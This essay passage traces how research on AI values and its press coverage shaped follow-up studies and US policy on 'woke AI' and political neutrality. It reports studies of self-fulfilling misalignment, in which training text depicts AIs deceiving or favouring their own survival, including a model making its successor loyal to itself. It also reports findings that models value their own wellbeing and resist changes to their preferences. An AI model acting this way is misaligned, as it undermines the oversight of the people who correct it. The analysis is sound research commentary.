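There is little direct evidence that publicity prompted this research. Neither Mahajan and colleagues nor Zhou and Ackerman cite a news report. The questions they studied, about answer formats and about the gap between models' stated values and their choices, also predate the dispute. Shen, Clark and Mitra posted a study of that gap in January 2025, a month before the CAIS paper. Researchers would probably have kept testing it regardless of press coverage.

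Scientists seldom cite the article or post that first drew their attention to a paper. Zhou and Ackerman open their abstract with the most widely shared finding, that models value people of some nationalities above others. They might have chosen it because it was famous or because it was the most worrying result in the paper it came from. These reasons are hard to separate because the finding became famous for being worrying.

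The forum's influence is just as hard to isolate. The same mentoring scheme, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, supported both follow-ups, and it belongs to roughly the community that argued about the CAIS paper online. Members of that community may have absorbed the objections without citing them. The MIT paper's influence has been uneven. Zhou and Ackerman don't cite it, and they elicited preferences using the CAIS method, with no neutral option, about fifteen months after Khan and colleagues criticised that format. Ordinary scientific debate probably explains most of the follow-up work, but not every criticism carried over into it.

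### Writing about AI as training data

News coverage could also affect research by changing the models that researchers study. Training text includes news articles, plot summaries of films and research papers about AI. If much of it describes AI systems that deceive people or put their own survival first, a model might learn that AI assistants behave this way and do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system.

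Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe their experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled test of the idea. They trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they used lists of terms to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines and other non-human beings as evil, about 9% of the main collection. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a difficult situation. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

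The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and offered it one acceptable and one harmful action. In the example they print, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 2,800 documents per question on each side. They did not cover the other 1,503 questions, which the researchers used to test whether what the models learned carried over to other situations.

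| Training text | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations the documents had not covered. Bad examples raised harmful choices by six points on the matching questions and had no effect on the rest. The evidence that alarming text makes models worse therefore comes mainly from the second row. But the filter there removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the hostile kind, so that result doesn't show which kind made the models worse.

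The effects partly survived fine-tuning, the second stage of training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model first trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But the harm lasted when they added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage.

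Tice and colleagues used forced-choice questions, which also featured in the argument over the CAIS paper. They averaged over both answer orders and four prompt formats, and compared models that answered identical questions, so a quirk of the format is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%. But they measured what a model picks in a described situation, and they concede that their models were too weak for tests of real action. They also trained each version only once, because a single run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip.

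The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of press coverage. The artificial documents were a mix of news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Tice and colleagues tried a variant based on fiction, and some of their later tests of good examples used stories that a partner organisation had collected, but they don't report a separate figure for news in their main results. A reporter who writes that AI puts its survival above human lives, a novelist, and a safety researcher who describes the danger in detail may all be contributing to the problem.

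The quantities also make it unlikely that coverage of two papers could have much effect by itself. The documents added in the main stage of training came to about five billion tokens, equal to five million articles of around 1,000 tokens each. Even a thousand versions of the TechCrunch and Forbes stories would come to one five-thousandth of that amount, and developers usually remove duplicates. Decades of films about murderous computers are a more plausible influence than a month of negative news coverage.

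A small amount of text could matter more for researchers who want to repeat the CAIS experiment. The paper prints its question in full and reports which countries GPT-4o favoured, and critics have since published objections and alternative wordings. A model trained on all this may recognise the question and repeat the reported answer, or give the one that people said it ought to give. Nobody has shown that this happened with the newer models that Arctotherium or Zhou and Ackerman tested. The original results can't have this problem, because nothing about the questions was online when Mazeika and colleagues put them to GPT-4o.

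## Effects on policy debate

A policy document that cites one of the two papers, or an article about it, is better evidence of influence than a statement that resembles the research. Politicians often talk about biased and dangerous AI, and both worries are older than the papers, so similar timing or language doesn't show influence. A study may have had an effect without being cited, since executive orders seldom cite sources and an adviser may read a study without mentioning it, but anyone who claims such an effect needs other evidence.

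### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he told an AI summit that day (Michigan Public, *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, 2025). The order lets federal agencies buy only LLMs that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means it is nonpartisan, and its developers do not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

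The order describes three incidents without citing either paper, any other study or any news report. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Like the CAIS questions, the question in the third incident sets two unlikely things against each other. The MIT researchers' warning applies more strongly to it, because one reply to one wording is much weaker evidence than thousands of answers.

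The CAIS paper would not have fit the order's argument well anyway. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that emergent values come from training text that many companies use, so a developer whose model picked up a political leaning this way would not have encoded it intentionally. The model might still fall short of the order's general demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools", but the order's main complaint is about agendas that people build into models.

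### The rules for buying AI

Russell Vought's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies in December how to carry out the order. It cites neither paper, and its footnotes cite only other government documents. Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to ask anyone selling an LLM for an acceptable use policy, a document summarizing the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the results and methods of the seller's bias tests.

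Vought's example of a bias test is a set of prompt pairs that make the same request about each political side. According to Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias*, Musk has complained about a result of this kind, citing cases where ChatGPT declined to write a positive poem about Donald Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden.

The Washington Examiner ran the headline "OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias". This is stronger than the memo, under which a vendor could apparently meet the minimum requirements without ever having tested its model for political bias.

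Vought doesn't explain what a good bias test looks like, and the MIT paper would have been useful here. GPT-4o gave every nationality the same score once Khan and colleagues let it answer "No preference". A company could add a neutral option to make its own model look unbiased, or leave it out to embarrass a competitor. An agency that asked for the methods would see which format the seller had used, but it would need to know that the format mattered.

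Influence is easy to trace when officials cite their sources. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* passed the requirements on to the department's purchasing staff. It cites Vought's memo by number, and the memo cites the order. These documents contain no similar citations of either paper on AI values.

### David Sacks and the CAIS paper

The findings reached David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a co-host of the podcast All-In. He discussed them on 24 October 2025, the day Pirate Wires began publishing Arctotherium's results, in an episode called *NBA Gambling Scandal, Tesla Trillion Dollar Vote, Billionaire Tax, Amazon Robots*. His co-host Jason Calacanis introduced the CAIS paper as showing biases about "race, gender, ethnicity" and described Arctotherium's update. Calacanis didn't mention the MIT paper or the missing neutral option.

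Sacks was more careful than many who wrote about the paper. He described what it "purports to show", called the results very concerning if true, and said he wanted the researchers to explain their methods before drawing conclusions. He added that in the past he would probably have gone with his opinion. But he soon suggested causes, including Wikipedia's choice of sources, the politics of technology workers and diversity programmes. He also criticised laws against "algorithmic discrimination", such as Colorado's, which he thinks force developers to build in bias.

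Rude Vulture's *David Sacks Discusses ‘Woke AI’ That Devalues White Men by Default* quotes Sacks but leaves out two of his qualifications, "what the paper purports to show is that" and "if the results are true", so he appears to state the findings as fact. The article mentions his caution in the next paragraph, where fewer people will see it.

The other hosts disagreed about regulation. Chamath Palihapitiya wanted new benchmarks and a single set of federal rules. David Friedberg warned against giving a regulator the power to decide what counts as bias, because "what you consider bias, someone else might consider fact." He expected customers to abandon biased models on their own.

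The episode is good evidence that the results reached a policymaker, but it also suggests that they had little to do with the July order. Sacks described the order as something "we did", yet three months later he had only just learned who wrote the paper, and nobody had briefed him on its methods. He could have mentioned the paper to colleagues before Vought issued his memo seven weeks after the episode, but nothing in the memo shows that he did.

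Press coverage of Google's Gemini is more likely to have influenced the order than coverage of the CAIS paper. The episode's notes link to a New York Post story from February 2024, a year before the paper, about Gemini's images of Founding Fathers, popes and Vikings. The order mentions the same three groups. It doesn't cite the story, so the match is only suggestive, but it is much closer than any match with the CAIS findings.

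### Congress and other bodies

At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because of its own conclusions about "moral" behaviour, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. Representative Eli Crane asked the panel whether people might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Both remarks would fit in a discussion of emergent values, but SecurityWeek traces the members' alarm more immediately to Anthropic's recent announcement that its Mythos model could get past traditional cybersecurity.

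A search by title found no congressional testimony that cites the CAIS paper, but this is weak evidence that the paper went unmentioned, because witnesses often describe a study without naming it. It remains unclear whether bills in Congress, state attorneys general or the International AI Safety Report drew on either study. Stephen Casper contributed to that report, but this doesn't show that it cites his paper. An attorney general who complains about biased chatbots may never have heard of either study.

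### Two stories from one set of findings

People have used the CAIS findings to argue that governments should insist on neutrality because models are politically biased, and also that governments should insist on safety because models acquire goals of their own. Both arguments have a basis in the paper. Mazeika and colleagues began with safety, writing in their abstract that the risk from AIs depends increasingly on "their propensities, including goals and values", but they also studied political bias.

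| Finding | Story it supports | What the MIT criticism does to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o values lives in some countries above others | Bias | Weakens it a great deal, since the differences vanished when the model had a neutral option |
| Newer models value some races and one sex above others, in Arctotherium's tests | Bias | Gives a reason to repeat the tests with a neutral option |
| Most models have similar preferences about American policies | Bias | Gives a reason to vary the format, though the MIT researchers did not test these questions |
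| GPT-4o rates its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American | Safety | Raises the same doubt about forced choices, again without a direct test |
| Preferences become more consistent in more capable models | Safety | Leaves it standing, since the MIT researchers did not compare weak models with strong ones |
| More capable models object more to large changes in their preferences | Safety | Gives a reason to vary the format, again without a direct test |

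The criticism most weakens the figures cited most often as evidence of bias. It doesn't show that the models are unbiased, however, since GPT-4o's leaning returns whenever it has to choose an answer. It also makes neutrality harder to certify, because a survey format that can create a bias can also hide one, so a model that passes one test may fail another.

The effect on the safety story depends on how far one takes the criticism. If a model makes up its preferences to suit each question, as Casper seems to think, there is less reason to fear that it is quietly pursuing a goal. But such a model still isn't safe, because its decisions could change with the phrasing of a request. The later finding that models don't write better for causes they rank highly challenges the safety story more directly, because it concerns motivation.

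The two stories can also call for conflicting remedies, one to keep values out of models and the other to put better values in. Mazeika and colleagues tried to reduce political bias by training a model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. That is a deliberate attempt to give a model particular political preferences, and under Trump's order a developer who did it might have to show that those preferences were not partisan or make them easy for users to find. Developers can comply by disclosing a model's instructions or test results, which eases the conflict but does not remove it.

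By May 2026 Sacks was combining the stories. He said that teaching an AI to lie is dangerous because "then the AI can lie to us about what it's doing", a remark Benzinga reported in connection with Musk's warnings about "woke" values. His argument holds only if a model trained to be evasive about politics will also become deceptive about its own actions. That may be true, but neither the CAIS paper nor the MIT paper tested it.

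### Measuring neutrality

A rule that requires neutrality needs a definition of it. Stray (2025) proposed one, "maximum equal approval", in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, which appeared eight days before the CAIS paper. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of an issue and ask whether it fairly included their view among others. Suppose 80% of conservatives and 30% of liberals approve of one answer, while 50% of each approve of another. Stray would choose the second, and would also prefer it to a bland answer that only 20% of each side approve of.

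Anyone can measure this, but someone still has to decide which sides count. Stray asks whether a model should make the case for a flat Earth in terms its believers would endorse, and observes that constantly hedging a fact as well supported as the Earth being round would be tiresome.

In March 2025 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, held a meeting on political slant in AI. Participants largely agreed that a government decree was unlikely to solve the problem. Legal scholar Eugene Volokh said that a law requiring models to be neutral would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Trump's order is narrower because it covers only what the government buys, and Sacks defended it on those grounds. Companies may still sell "woke" models to other customers.

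Late in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of political bias in their own models. Andrew Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) describes how both companies wrote a structured set of political prompts, gave them to their models, and had other automated systems score the answers. OpenAI distinguished five kinds of bias. Anthropic set a goal of "even-handedness" and released its test for others to use. Hall calls the studies serious and thoughtful, and notes that automatic scoring makes them easy to repeat on a large scale.

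These tests let a model write a balanced answer instead of picking A or B, which is an advantage over the CAIS questions. But the results depend on the grader, and Hall's main objection is that both companies used their own models to do the grading. A model may not detect a bias that it shares. In Hall's research, models' ratings of political slant also often differed from those of ordinary Americans. He argues that even if the grading were perfect, the public would be unlikely to trust companies that grade their own models.

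The MIT paper suggests a further problem that swapping graders would not fix. Models' ratings of cover letters often changed with the rating scale, the role the model was assigned, or whether it was asked for reasons. A company that uses a model to grade political answers ought to vary these conditions and report how much the scores change.

Hall and his colleagues Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had models answer contentious questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and asked a representative sample of Americans to rate the answers. On average, people saw a noticeable left-wing slant in every major model except Gemini. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers as better.

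People judged Grok the most left-wing model, although Arctotherium had found Grok 4 Fast the most even-handed in valuing lives. Both results could be right. A model might value everyone's life equally and still favor the Democratic position when it writes about the death penalty, so passing one of these tests is little evidence that it would pass the other.

Hall exaggerates a little himself. Early in the article he writes that "even Democrats" saw a left-wing bias in almost all models, but he later gives the figure as three out of five. He discloses that Meta, which makes competing models, pays him to advise it on unrelated matters.

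A model's average political score can also hide extreme positions on individual issues. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 31 models to vote on 495 bills from Congress, decide 59 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 survey questions. They placed the models on the same scales as legislators, judges and voters. On the main party divide in Congress, the models fell between Democrats and Republicans. But a single model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another, and these positions partly cancelled out in the overall score. An agency that looked only at that score might buy such a model believing it to be moderate.

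The researchers found that models gave very consistent answers when a prompt was repeated, but this doesn't address the MIT criticism, which is about changing the prompt. The models looked more Democratic in the survey, where they had to support or oppose each proposal in a single word, than they did on bills, where they could abstain. The subjects and comparison groups also differed, so the answer format may not explain the gap.

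Aldahoul and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment in which voters who discussed political issues with a chatbot became up to five percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference, even when they were only looking for information. This effect is the best reason to care about slant, whether the chatbot has values or merely produces slanted text.

### The dispute over "free will"

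A dispute over a different question showed how much a headline can change a policy argument. On November 25, Axios published Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) under the headline "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". The article's opening sentence is milder, describing a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Free will comes up in the next sentence, where critics warn of a slippery slope. The headline presented the critics' prediction as the subject of the leaders' dispute.

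Mills relied on people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and on past remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to her sources, some employees think that humanity will hand authority to AI systems, and in many cases should. Amodei had told an interviewer in February that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills also included his view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and a spokesperson's statement that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The word "clash" is also strong, since she acknowledged that the critics had not yet named the company.

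Amodei replied on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in *Newsweek*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that the reporting had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI doing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by the story. Within a day, readers could find one headline about Anthropic's vision of surrendering human agency and another about its chief executive warning against handing control to AI.

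Amodei was mostly denying the headline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address the remarks Mills quoted. He pointed instead to other essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. His denial also concerned his own opinion, so it doesn't show what his employees think.

His distinction between governing and doing a task is sensible, but some jobs involve both. A system that handles disability claims from start to finish is doing a task, but to a woman whose claim it rejects, it is also governing. Safety-critical decisions can easily involve both too.

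Everyone in the debate also had a commercial interest. Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reported this accusation alongside the news that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their price on the day the company went public. At least one competitor, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

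The argument had begun before the scoop. In June, Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quoted the AI researcher Joshua Achiam on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Achiam thought the constitution might give Claude a great deal of authority to make ethical decisions, perhaps "even a mandate". He was worried about values a company deliberately writes down, whereas the CAIS paper is about values nobody chose.

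Whether people should hand decisions to AI is also a separate question from whether AI has values. Governments have used lotteries, which have no values, to choose which young men go to war, and a model could have firm values but no power to act on them. The two papers matter to the debate about handing over decisions mainly as evidence of how well a model would decide.
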